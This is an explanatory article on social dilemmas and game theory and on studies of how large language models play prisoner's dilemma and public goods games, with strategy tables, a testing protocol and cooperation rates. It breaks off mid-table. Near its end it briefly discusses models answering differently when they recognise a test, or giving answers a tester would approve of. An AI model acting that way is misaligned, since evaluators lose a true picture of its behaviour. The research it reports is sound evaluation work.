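# How Large Language Models Play Cooperation Games, and Whether to Rely on Their Advice in Strategic Choices

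## Recognizing a social dilemma in a decision about sharing

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all of them do better if everyone cooperates than if no one does. Neighbours who share a well in a dry summer face one, and so, often, do companies that could warn each other about cyberattacks. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, reduces such situations to small games with a number for each outcome. For decades, economists have paid volunteers to play these games. Researchers now test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on the same games because people have begun to ask the models for strategic advice and to let them act in negotiations and purchases. The results vary a great deal from model to model, and they are of little use to anyone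 who cannot tell which game a real decision resembles.

Cooperating means taking the action that benefits the others but leaves oneself worse off, and defecting means not taking it. Neither word implies praise or blame, and in some of the cases below defecting is clearly the right choice.

### Two firms and four outcomes

Suppose two firms in the same industry each keep records of security incidents, including what the attackers tried, what worked, and how the firm noticed. Each firm must decide whether to send its records to the other. Sending them costs the sender 2, in staff time and in embarrassment if the records leak. The receiver gains 5 because it can block an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. The units could be tens of thousands of dollars. The firms decide at the same time, and they have no binding contract. In each cell of the table, the first number is Firm A's payoff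 and the second is Firm B's.

| | Firm B shares | Firm B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A shares** | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| **Firm A withholds** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

If Firm B shares, Firm A gets 3 by sharing and 5 by withholding. If Firm B withholds, Firm A gets −2 by sharing and 0 by withholding. Withholding gives Firm A 2 more in either case, so Firm A does not need to guess what Firm B will do. Game theorists say that withholding strictly dominates sharing. The same is true for Firm B, so if each firm considers only its own payoff, both withhold and get 0, when they could each have had 3 by sharing.

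That bottom-right cell is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A firm that shares can gain 2 by withholding instead, whether or not the other firm shares. When both withhold, neither can gain by switching, so the outcome is stable, but that doesn't mean it is good for them.

This is the prisoner's dilemma, the two-player form of the social dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces it to an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran at the Rand Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two suspects in separate cells, each offered leniency for confessing. Researchers label the four payoffs T (the temptation to defect on a cooperator, here 5), R (the reward for mutual cooperation, 3), P (the punishment for mutual defection, 0) and S (the sucker's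 payoff for cooperating alone, −2). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, add a second condition that many experimenters also impose, 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation gives the largest combined payoff. The firms' payoffs meet this condition, since 6 is greater than 3, so the firms could not do better by taking turns defecting.

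The dominance argument depends only on the order of each firm's own payoffs. The firms can differ in size and in how much they gain, and there is no need to compare what a dollar is worth to each. But the order has to hold for both firms. If Firm B's records were worth only 1 to Firm A, Firm A would lose 2 and gain 1 under mutual sharing, so it would prefer no exchange.

### When the firms meet again

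Firms in one industry rarely face each other once. If they decide every quarter, and each sees what the other did last time, then a firm that withholds today may find the other withholding tomorrow. The usual way to model this is a continuation probability, δ, the chance that another round follows the present one. (Some studies give the chance w that the game stops after a round, in which case δ = 1 − w.)

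In a repeated game, a strategy is a rule that sets a player's choice for every possible history of earlier rounds. Tit-for-tat shares in the first round and then copies whatever the other firm did in the round before. Grim trigger shares until someone withholds, then withholds forever. Both are forms of conditional cooperation, which means cooperating when others do and withdrawing when they do not. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) uses these and several other strategies to describe how players behave. Most of them can be written as a table of five decisions.

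| Strategy | First round | After both shared | After only the other withheld | After only this firm withheld | After both withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | share | share | withhold | share | withhold |
| Grim trigger | share | share | withhold | withhold | withhold |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | share | share | withhold | withhold | share |
| Forgiver | share | share | withhold | share | share |
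| Always defect | withhold | withhold | withhold | withhold | withhold |

Generous tit-for-tat is the same as tit-for-tat, except that it sometimes shares after the other firm has withheld. The differences between these strategies matter when something goes wrong, such as one firm missing a report by accident. Two grim-trigger firms would then never share again. Two tit-for-tat firms would retaliate in alternate quarters, one sharing while the other withholds, and average 1.5 a round instead of 3. Two win-stay, lose-shift firms would both withhold once and then resume sharing.

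How large must δ be for sharing to pay? Grim trigger is the natural opponent to test against, since no strategy punishes a defection harder. Against it, a firm that always shares gets 3 now, 3 in the next round if there is one, and so on:

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A firm that withholds gets 5 now and 0 ever after. Sharing is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, which gives δ ≥ 0.4. With letters in place of numbers, cooperating yields R/(1 − δ), defecting yields T + δP/(1 − δ), and the condition becomes

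δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is what a firm gains by defecting once, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff from exploiting a cooperator and the payoff from mutual defection. In the two-firm example the fraction is 2/5, which is also the cost of sharing divided by its benefit. Tit-for-tat happens to give the same threshold here.

In practice, cooperation requires more than a 40% chance of another quarter, partly because the derivation leaves out delays in detection. If a firm takes an extra round to notice that the other has held something back, the defector collects 5 twice, the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.4, and the threshold rises to about 0.63. Withheld incident reports are hard to notice, so this is probably the more realistic of the two figures.

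The other reason is that Firm B may not be playing grim trigger. Both firms always withholding is also an equilibrium at any δ, because neither gains by being the only one to share, so repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose Firm A thinks Firm B is equally likely to play grim trigger or always withhold. If Firm A plays grim trigger, it earns 3/(1 − δ) against grim trigger and −2 against a firm that always withholds. If Firm A always withholds, it earns 5 and 0 respectively. Grim trigger therefore has the higher expected payoff only when δ is above 4/7, or about 0.57. Game theorists call cooperation risk-dominant above that threshold.

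Experiments with human players support this. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants who played prisoner's dilemmas, most of them repeated with a random end. By their seventh game, participants cooperated in the opening round 14% of the time where the payoffs and δ ruled out a cooperative equilibrium, and 49% where they allowed one. Even where cooperation was also risk-dominant, the figure was only 56%. The effect of δ grew with experience. For payoffs slightly more favorable to cooperation than those of the two firms, raising δ from about 0.1 to about 0.9 is predicted, based on the pooled data, to add 13 percentage points to cooperation in people's first repeated game and 61 points by their fifteenth.

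### A known last round

Now suppose the firms agree on a pilot scheme of exactly ten quarters. In the tenth, there is no future cooperation to protect, so the firms are back in the one-shot game and each does better by withholding. In the ninth, both firms know that sharing won't change what the other does in the tenth, so each withholds then as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter. This is called backward induction, and it predicts that purely self-interested firms won't share in any quarter.

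Pal and colleagues point out that defecting in the last round is optimal whatever a player believes about the other. Every earlier step of the backward induction argument rests on a belief that the other firm will reason the same way, which makes the argument weaker than it looks. Against a firm that plays tit-for-tat, sharing for nine quarters and withholding in the tenth earns 32, sharing throughout earns 30, and withholding from the start earns 5. An adviser that used backward induction to recommend withholding from the start could leave Firm A 27 worse off than if it had withheld only in the tenth quarter.

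John Nash made much the same complaint about Flood and Dresher's experiment, in which two colleagues played a hundred rounds and often cooperated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash separated games with a fixed end from games with an uncertain one, described the strategy now called grim trigger, and doubted that people could reason backwards through a hundred moves. People mostly do not reason this way. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) gives a human benchmark of 10 to 20% cooperation in the final round of such games. The practical lesson for the firms is to leave the end date open if they can.

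### Four firms and a common pot

With more than two parties, the standard model is the public goods game, in which players choose how much to pay into a pot that the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, use a typical version. Four players hold 20 tokens each, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each of the four, the contributor included. A player's payoff is

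20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions

A token in the pot is therefore worth 1.6 to the group and 0.4 to the player who gave it up. An industry clearing house for incident reports has roughly this shape, with effort in place of tokens. If each player gives everything or nothing, the payoffs are these:

| Players who give all 20 | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets |
|---|---|---|
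| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

All four players do better if everyone contributes, ending with 32 tokens each, than if no one does, ending with 20. But if one player stops contributing while the other three continue, that player gets 44 and the others get 24 each. Keeping the 20 tokens earns a player 12 more than contributing them, whatever the others do, so contributing nothing is the dominant choice and the only equilibrium. The dilemma exists only when each player's return per token contributed is between 0.25 and 1. Above 1, contributors get back more than they put in, so they gain by contributing. Below 0.25, the four players together get back less than they put in, so the group does best when no one contributes.

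### Nearly the same decision, a different game

The two-firm table is fragile in the same way. The costs and benefits of sharing data are guesses, and a small change in one of them can reverse the advice that follows from the table. Someone new to the field is more likely to make a mistake in these guesses than in the algebra.

| What changes | Both share (R) | Withhold while the other shares (T) | Neither shares (P) | Share alone (S) | Resulting game |
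|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 5 | 0 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The sharer also gains 3 from its own sharing | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Harmony game |
| The records help only if both firms send them | 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 | Stag hunt |
| The receiver gains 1, not 5 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | Wasteful sharing |

In the harmony game, a firm benefits from its own sharing, perhaps because writing up an incident properly reveals a weakness in its defences. If sharing has a cost of 2 and returns 3 to the firm, it is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so the firm's own interest does not conflict with the joint interest. If firms in this position still do not share, the likely cause is habit or a misreading of the costs.

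The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can bring down a stag only by working together. Suppose an attack pattern shows up only when analysts combine both firms' records. Then each firm does best by matching the other's choice, so the game has two equilibria. Either both firms share and get 3 each, or both withhold and get 0. Firm A should share if it puts the chance that Firm B will share above 40%. A credible promise to share is enough to secure cooperation, because neither firm has a reason to break it. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma a bare promise changes nothing, though a contract with a penalty of more than 2 for withholding would make sharing the better choice. Atella-Suri and Kube ran a four-player relative of the stag hunt next to their public goods game. In it a player gets 20 minus their own effort plus 1.6 times the lowest effort in the group. Full effort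 by all pays 32 each and no effort pays 20, as in the public goods game, but nobody can gain by slacking while the others work.

Dal Bó and Fréchette remark that repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a high enough δ are in a way coordination games. When δ is that high, Firm A's long-run choice between grim trigger and always withholding is a stag hunt, and the better option depends on what Firm A believes Firm B will do.

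In the last row, sharing costs the sharer 2 and gives the receiver 1, perhaps because lawyers must strip so much customer data from each record that little of use remains. Each firm loses 1 if both share. Withholding is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but here it is also best for the pair. An adviser that favors cooperation would do harm in this case, and one that treats every sharing decision as a prisoner's dilemma would miss the gains in the two rows above. The numbers to settle before asking for advice are therefore what sharing costs, what the receiver gains, and how much of that gain comes back to the sharer or depends on the other side also sharing.

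### What people do

Dominance applies to a player who cares only about the payoffs in the table, and many people evidently care about something else as well. Affonso cites earlier meta-analyses in which people, on average, cooperated about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and contributed 37.7% of their endowments in public goods games, or 7.5 tokens out of 20. Researchers usually compare a model with these two averages to judge whether it is more or less cooperative than people.

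These cooperation rates are averages over very different experiments, and the rate in a particular game can differ greatly from them. In Atella-Suri and Kube's experiment in Bonn, participants who knew that nobody in their group could use AI contributed an average of 9.53 of their 20 tokens, nearly half. Payoffs also affect the rate, though researchers disagree about which payoffs matter. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018), a meta-study of 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants, found that the risk of cooperating alone best explained the differences between one-shot games. Mengel wrote for the LSE that fear of being the sucker stops people from cooperating more often than greed does. But when Gächter and colleagues reanalyzed the same data using only the games that met both payoff conditions given above, the effect of risk disappeared. In their own experiments,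 with 1,993 participants, the only consistent result was that people cooperate more when mutual cooperation gains more over mutual defection. Their finding is the better guide for sharing decisions that satisfy both conditions, because they varied the payoffs within a fixed design instead of relying on differences between other people's studies.

### Whose payoff counts

A language model can have one of four roles in the two firms' decision, and the right answer depends on the role. A player is one of the parties and collects points for itself, which is how most laboratory tests use language models. An adviser makes recommendations to its principal, the person or organization it works for, and the principal decides. A delegate decides for its principal. A mediator serves all the parties. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a third party to which players can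 hand over their decisions, and which then acts according to which players have done so.

Suppose the firms meet once, with the original payoffs. An adviser or delegate that considers only Firm A's money should recommend withholding or withhold, respectively. If Firm A also puts some weight on Firm B's money, perhaps because they have the same parent company, sharing becomes the better choice once that weight passes 40%, because sharing costs Firm A 2 and gains Firm B 5. A cooperative player in a laboratory test gives up only its own points, but a delegate that shares out of the same tendency spends its principal's money, and the test score doesn't show whether the principal would have agreed.

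A mediator that serves both firms has no dilemma about what to aim for, because the outcomes are worth a combined 6 to the firms if both share, 3 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The difficult decision is now whether each firm should let the mediator choose for it, which depends on what the mediator will do if only one firm delegates.

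## Measuring a model's strategy

A model that cooperates in every round of a repeated game may be playing tit-for-tat, grim trigger or Forgiver, or it may cooperate unconditionally. If its opponent never defects, its moves fit all of these strategies. Pal and colleagues had five language models play a prisoner's dilemma of at least ten rounds against each other and against copies of themselves. Every model cooperated in every round of all fifteen games. But when the researchers asked the models what they would do after a defection, the answers amounted to five different strategies. Predicting how a model will respond to a partner that defects therefore requires those answers as well as the record of its moves.

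### Recording play or asking about every case

Economists face the same choice with human participants. In the direct-response method, people play and the researcher records their moves. In the strategy method, people state in advance what they would do in each situation that could arise. According to *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025), direct responses often don't reveal a player's whole strategy, but asking for it can distort behaviour. However, *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) cites a survey in which most studies found similar behaviour under both methods, and work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which people's stated strategies were distributed much like those estimated from their play. This may not hold for language models, so it is worth using both methods and comparing the results.

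Researchers can learn more from recorded play if they control the opponent. Affonso includes opponents that follow fixed rules, so every model faces the same behaviour. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three older models play 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a set probability. This makes it likely that a model will face defection after it cooperates and cooperation after it defects. The researchers then calculated which well-known strategies best explained the models' moves.

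The result of such a calculation depends on which strategies are on the list of candidates. Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained classifiers on games played by four strategies (tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift, always cooperate and always defect) and used them to label the play of language models. These classifiers would label a model playing grim trigger as some mixture of those four. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, estimated how often models cooperated after each outcome of the previous round, which requires no list. Pal and colleagues caution against treating those rates as strategies, because the models had access to up to 20 earlier rounds. The rate after mutual defection, for instance, averages over very different histories.

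### Five questions, fifty times each

Pal and colleagues put each case to the model directly. They tell the model that it is interacting with another agent over several rounds and that each will choose L or R without knowing the other's choice, and they give the payoff for each combination. L is the cooperative option, but the prompt never mentions cooperation, defection or prisoners. They then state what both players chose in the previous round and ask for a single letter with no explanation. The payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

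The question has five versions, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The researchers asked each version 50 times, for a total of 250 calls per model. The share of L answers to each version estimates the model's probability of cooperating in that situation. Together, the five probabilities define a memory-1 strategy, which depends only on the previous round. Tit-for-tat, for example, is (1; 1, 0, 1, 0), in the order of the columns below. The table gives the number of cooperative answers out of 50.

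| Model | First round | After both cooperated | After only the other defected | After only the model defected | After both defected | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver |
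| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have released newer ones since, so the method will stay useful longer than the numbers. The strategy names in the last column are also less precise than they look, so the figures in each row are a safer guide. Gemini cooperated in 21 of 50 trials after mutual defection, which is compatible with a true rate from 29% to 56%. A strict cutoff at 50% would classify its strategy as grim trigger. The difference matters because only win-stay, lose-shift players recover from an accident.

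The models differ little in the first two columns. They differ most in what they do after taking advantage of the other player. Claude and Llama go back to cooperating, while GPT-4o keeps defecting.

### Partners and rivals

The five probabilities are enough to calculate how a strategy would do against opponents the model has never met. Pal and colleagues use this calculation to classify strategies. A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no opponent can earn more against it than it earns against a copy of itself. A partner is a Nash equilibrium strategy that also cooperates fully with its copy. A rival never earns less than any opponent it plays. Always defecting is a rival strategy. Grim trigger is both a partner and a rival in a game that never ends, because the one round in which it earns less than its opponent does not affect the long-run average.

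In the endless game, all five models' strategies are partners, and GPT-4o's grim trigger is also a rival. With a 1% chance of stopping after each round (δ = 0.99), only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies are still partners. Claude's Forgiver shows why. An opponent that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in the second, when Forgiver retaliates. Forgiver then returns to cooperating because both have just defected, and the cycle starts again. Over each pair of rounds the defector earns 5 + δ, against 3 + 3δ for cooperating. Defecting is better when

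5 + δ > 3 + 3δ

which is true for any δ below 1. At δ = 0.99 the defector gains only about 0.3%, so losing the label means little. At δ = 0.5 it gains 22%, which is a real weakness.

The label also depends on the payoffs. With the two firms' payoffs, the defector gets 5 and then 0, and the condition becomes 5 > 3 + 3δ. Forgiver is then a partner whenever δ is at least 2/3. Because a published label applies only to the payoffs used to derive it, a firm should redo this calculation with its own numbers.

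Pal and colleagues also calculated how the five strategies would score against each other in fifteen versions of the game. Claude's came first in 12 of them. This is weaker evidence for Forgiver than it sounds, because the strategies nearly always cooperate with each other and the margins are tiny. In the basic version, GPT-5 beat Claude by 14.9793 points to 14.9792. Adding a few constant defectors would have lowered Forgiver's score much more than grim trigger's.

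### Does the strategy follow the incentives?

A model could give sensible answers to one set of payoffs by luck or habit. The better test is to change the incentives and see whether its answers change in the right direction, which Pal and colleagues did in several ways.

| Model | Game more likely to stop | Cooperating costs more | Last of exactly ten rounds | One-shot game, cooperative answers |
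|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No change | No change until the extreme case | Cooperated | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Less cooperation | Less cooperation | Cooperated | 8 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | Erratic | Less cooperation | Cooperated | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | Less cooperation | Less cooperation | Defected | 0 of 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No change | Erratic | Cooperated | 50 of 50 |

For the first column, the prompt included an added sentence giving the chance, from 1% to 50%, that the game stops after each round. A shorter expected future should make players less cooperative or less forgiving, and Gemini and GPT-5 changed in that direction. Claude played Forgiver throughout, even at 50%. Llama switched to grim trigger once the prompt mentioned stopping, regardless of the stated chance. How readily GPT-4o cooperated after mutual defection varied without a pattern.

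Llama's strategy was an equilibrium at every value of δ tested, while the two models that adjusted sensibly to δ did not have an equilibrium strategy at any of them. Llama played grim trigger, which is an equilibrium in this game for any δ of at least 0.5, the lowest value in the test. A test at a single value of δ could therefore have ranked Llama above GPT-5, even though Llama did not adjust its strategy to δ.

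For the second column, mutual cooperation always paid 10, mutual defection paid x, and a player gained x by defecting, whatever the other did. The researchers raised x from 0 to 10. Gemini opened with cooperation in all 50 trials at x = 0 but only 5 at x = 9. After a round in which only the other player defected, Llama cooperated 50, 43, 13, 30, 17, 5, 17, 18, 22, 17 and 47 times as x rose. The last figure is the strangest, because at x = 10 mutual cooperation pays no more than mutual defection, so there is no reason to cooperate. At x = 10, the study's closest setting to the wasteful-sharing case, Claude, GPT-4o and Llama still wrongly opened with cooperation in all 50 trials, against 14 for Gemini and 8 for GPT-5.

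The ten-round game is informative because defecting in the last round requires only noticing that it is the last, not backward induction. In every game, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, while the other four models cooperated in all ten. Claude and GPT-4o had defected in all 50 trials of the one-shot game, which has the same incentives as a last round. They evidently could find the selfish move but did not use it in the last round of the longer game.

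More favorable readings are possible. Nine rounds of cooperation may be a reason to cooperate in the last one, as they are for the minority of people who do so. The test conditions also differed. The researchers set GPT-5 to high reasoning effort, while GPT-4o and Llama, which are not reasoning models, had to reply immediately with one letter. Each pair played only one such game.

### What a single previous round leaves out

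Memory-1 prompts describe only the last round, so using them to measure a strategy means assuming that earlier rounds don't matter. Pal and colleagues tested this assumption by describing the last two rounds, and some models chose differently. Claude, the Forgiver, always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation in the original test, but it never did when the prompt added that only the other player had defected in the round before. Llama cooperated in 13 of 50 trials when the prompt described only the last round and the other player alone had defected in it. It cooperated in 38 when that defection followed a round of mutual cooperation, but in only 3 when the defection came in the first round of the game. Llama's strategy looked like a partner's when measured with one round of memory, but with two rounds it was not even an equilibrium.

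Longer histories can have larger effects, making a model either more or less cooperative. In Fontana and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 learned to defect within about ten rounds against an opponent that always defected. When it could see the full history, it drifted back and was cooperating fully after round 50. With only the latest ten rounds in the prompt, it kept defecting. *The Memory Curse* (2026), according to its subtitle, links expanded recall to less cooperative intent in newer models. A test should therefore show the model about as much history as it will see in use.

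### Checking that the model has understood the game

A strange move may reflect a strategy or a misreading of the rules, and we can't tell which from the move alone. Fontana and colleagues tested for misreading by asking the models questions with known answers during the game. The questions covered the rules (such as the lowest possible payoff in a round), the history (such as what a player did in round 5), and the current state (such as a player's total so far). With the final version of the prompt, the models' accuracy was mostly between 80% and 100%.

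When an earlier version of the prompt left out the running totals, Llama 2 did badly on questions that required it to count or add. Stating the totals was an easy fix that brought it close to perfect. Without the questions, the researchers might have mistaken an arithmetic problem for a character trait. More recent work still uses such quizzes. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) gives models four before play begins.

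Passing the quiz is not enough, as Llama 2's drift back to cooperation shows. A model can also hold a reasonable belief about its opponent and fail to act on it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared the moves of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with the best responses to its own stated beliefs. In repeated games, following those beliefs would have raised its expected payoff in 8.5% of trials with two actions and 28.1% with three. It helps to ask a model what it expects the other party to do, then check whether its choice fits.

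### Other ways to get a false reading

The prisoner's dilemma is one of the most written-about games, and a model may reproduce material from its training data when playing it. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that this data probably includes published experiments, so a model may repeat their results without working anything out. Pal and colleagues' neutral letters help a little, but the game is still easy to recognize because its payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 are the ones Robert Axelrod used in his famous computer tournaments around 1980.

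Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested for this by changing the payoffs of a ten-round game so that cooperating was always the better choice. He gave the game to small models with downloadable weights. Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, cooperated in all of the first nine rounds and then defected in 32% of last rounds. Defecting lowered its payoff, but it is what the standard account of the game predicts for the last round. GPT-5's last-round defection could in principle have the same source. Pal and colleagues' ten-round game cannot rule that out, although GPT-5's response to rising costs is some evidence against it. Asking a model whether it recognizes the game is no substitute for changing the payoffs, because in Bin Tareaf's tests, whether a model could name the game did not predict how it played.

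The labels on the options can affect a model's choices more than the payoffs do. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) tested three mid-sized and large open models, which cooperated in 89% to 100% of rounds when the options were called Cooperate and Defect. When the options were called Circle and Square, with the same payoffs, the models cooperated in only 36% to 52% of rounds. The order of the options also matters. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the two actions, cooperation fell by 58 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and by 40 for Llama 3.1.

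This matters for Pal and colleagues' results because in their prompt L is always the cooperative option and always comes first, so a model biased toward L would look cooperative. Such a bias can't explain the choices of Claude, GPT-4o or GPT-5, which never chose L in the one-shot game. Llama chose L 50 times out of 50, and only a test with the letters swapped would show whether it was cooperating.

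Small samples leave a model's cooperation rate uncertain. If a model defects in all of 10 trials, its true cooperation rate could still be as high as 28%, while 50 trials lower that limit to 7%. But repeating the same prompt gives little evidence of what the model would do if the prompt were worded differently. Pal and colleagues set most of the models to a temperature of zero, which makes the output as predictable as possible, so fifty trials could produce fifty identical answers. It is better to use some of the calls to test variations of the prompt.

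The prompt may also leave the goal open. Pal and colleagues' prompt says that the reward is the total number of points, but not that the model should try to maximize it. Adding one sentence about the aim made several of the models defect almost every time. The original prompt also doesn't say who the other agent is. Za, Panos and Čuhel tested seven frontier models in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* and found that cooperation depended on whether the model inferred that the other player's choices would be correlated with its own. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a copy of themselves. A model that takes "another agent" to mean a copy of itself may cooperate more than it would with a rival firm.

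Finally, a model may behave differently if it identifies the question as a test. A prompt that contains only letters and points looks like an experiment, and a model trained to be agreeable might give the answer a tester seems likely to approve of. Experimenters have the same concern about people, which is why *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects* describes the dilemma as a choice between a green and a blue investment project. Researchers can go further by presenting the payoffs as part of an ordinary work task, such as making a recommendation on a draft data-sharing agreement. If the answer changes, the abstract result is not a safe guide to the real task, though identifying the question as a test is only one possible cause of the change.

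### A protocol

This version uses the two firms' payoffs from the first section. It needs a few thousand short calls, which a simple script can make.

1. Write the prompt with the real payoffs, the chance of another round, the identity of the other party and a goal instruction, which is the sentence that tells the model what to aim for. Record the exact model version and settings.
2. Ask for the payoffs in all four outcomes, the moves in the last round and the running totals. Revise the prompt until the model gets nearly all of them right.
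3. Ask the five memory-1 questions 50 times each, every time in a fresh conversation. Then swap the labels and the order of the options and ask again. A gap of more than about 20 percentage points between the two sets is unlikely to be chance.
4. Change what should matter. If the goal is Firm A's own payoff, cooperation should be lower at δ = 0.2 than at δ = 0.9, and should disappear in an announced last round. It should be complete in the harmony game and absent when sharing is wasteful.
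5. Change what should not matter, for example by multiplying every payoff by ten or telling a different story around the same numbers. Huynh and colleagues found that both the size of the payoffs and the language of the prompt, English or Vietnamese, affected the strategies they inferred.
6. Describe two or more past rounds for the situations that are most likely to come up. Then have the model play whole games against tit-for-tat, a constant defector and a random player, and compare its moves with the answers from step 3.
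7. Calculate what a constant defector would earn against the measured strategy, using the real payoffs and δ. If that is more than mutual cooperation pays, the other party has a reason to exploit the model.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 4 whenever the developer updates the model.

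## How cooperative models are in the prisoner's dilemma

Published cooperation rates for language models range from almost zero to 100%, and the same model can fall near either end. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in the first round of every ten-round cooperation game that Affonso gave it, but it defected almost every time in the one-shot games that Tewolde and colleagues gave it. A firm that saw only one of these results would expect the wrong behaviour in the other setting, so a cooperation rate is of little use without a description of the game.

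### Early results

The first studies disagreed about whether models were nicer or harsher than people. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 cooperated with a cooperative partner, but if the partner defected once, GPT-4 kept defecting even when the partner cooperated for the rest of the game. GPT-4 became more forgiving when the prompt explained that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

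Fontana and colleagues found almost the opposite in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Both cooperated more than people typically do, and they rarely retaliated as long as the opponent defected in fewer than about 30% of rounds. But Llama 2's successor, Llama 3, exploited its opponents unless they always cooperated, so what a user had learned about one version could be wrong for the next.

### Twenty-five models in ten-round games

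Affonso has the widest comparison so far, with 25 models from seven developers, 38 games and 51,906 trials. The cooperation rates are averages over ten of those games, although the paper sometimes labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates. Four of the ten are versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three are public goods games. The other three involve a shared resource that collapses if players harvest too much, a restaurant bill split equally, and a bar worth visiting only when it isn't crowded.

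Two of the four prisoner's dilemmas also fail the condition 2R > T + S. R is 3 and S is 0 in all four, while T is 4, 5, 6 or 7. Players who take turns defecting average the same payoff as under mutual cooperation when T is 6, and a higher one when T is 7. A model that sometimes defects when T is 7 may therefore be earning both players more than mutual cooperation would.

The prompt gives the number of rounds and the full history, and uses neutral letters for the options. Affonso's printed example gives the payoffs in points but doesn't include a goal for the model.

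Sixteen models, most of them small and cheap, played each other, copies of themselves, and scripted strategies such as tit-for-tat and always defect. Nine larger models played only the scripted strategies, and only once in each combination. All figures in the table are percentages. The two middle columns give the share of rounds in which the model cooperated right after the other player cooperated or defected.

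| Model | Cooperation rate | After the other cooperated | After the other defected | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 | Models and scripts |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking | 39.3 | 67.9 | 3.7 | Models and scripts |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | Scripts |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9 | 91.7 | 4.1 | Scripts |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4 | 90.4 | 4.1 | Scripts |
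| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | Scripts |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3 | 67.2 | 18.3 | Models and scripts |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1 | 35.0 | 5.9 | Models and scripts |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5 | 62.9 | 5.6 | Models and scripts |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | Scripts |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | Models and scripts |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3 | 10.5 | 2.8 | Models and scripts |
| GPT-5.3 | 23.0 | 34.0 | 1.8 | Scripts |
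| GPT-5.4 | 48.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 | Scripts |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | Models and scripts |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5 | 54.0 | 11.1 | Models and scripts |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 26.5 | 50.1 | 6.6 | Models and scripts |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 | Models and scripts |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | Scripts |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | Scripts |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.0 | 54.8 | 8.8 | Models and scripts |
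| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6 | 50.7 | 22.8 | Models and scripts |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 | Models and scripts |
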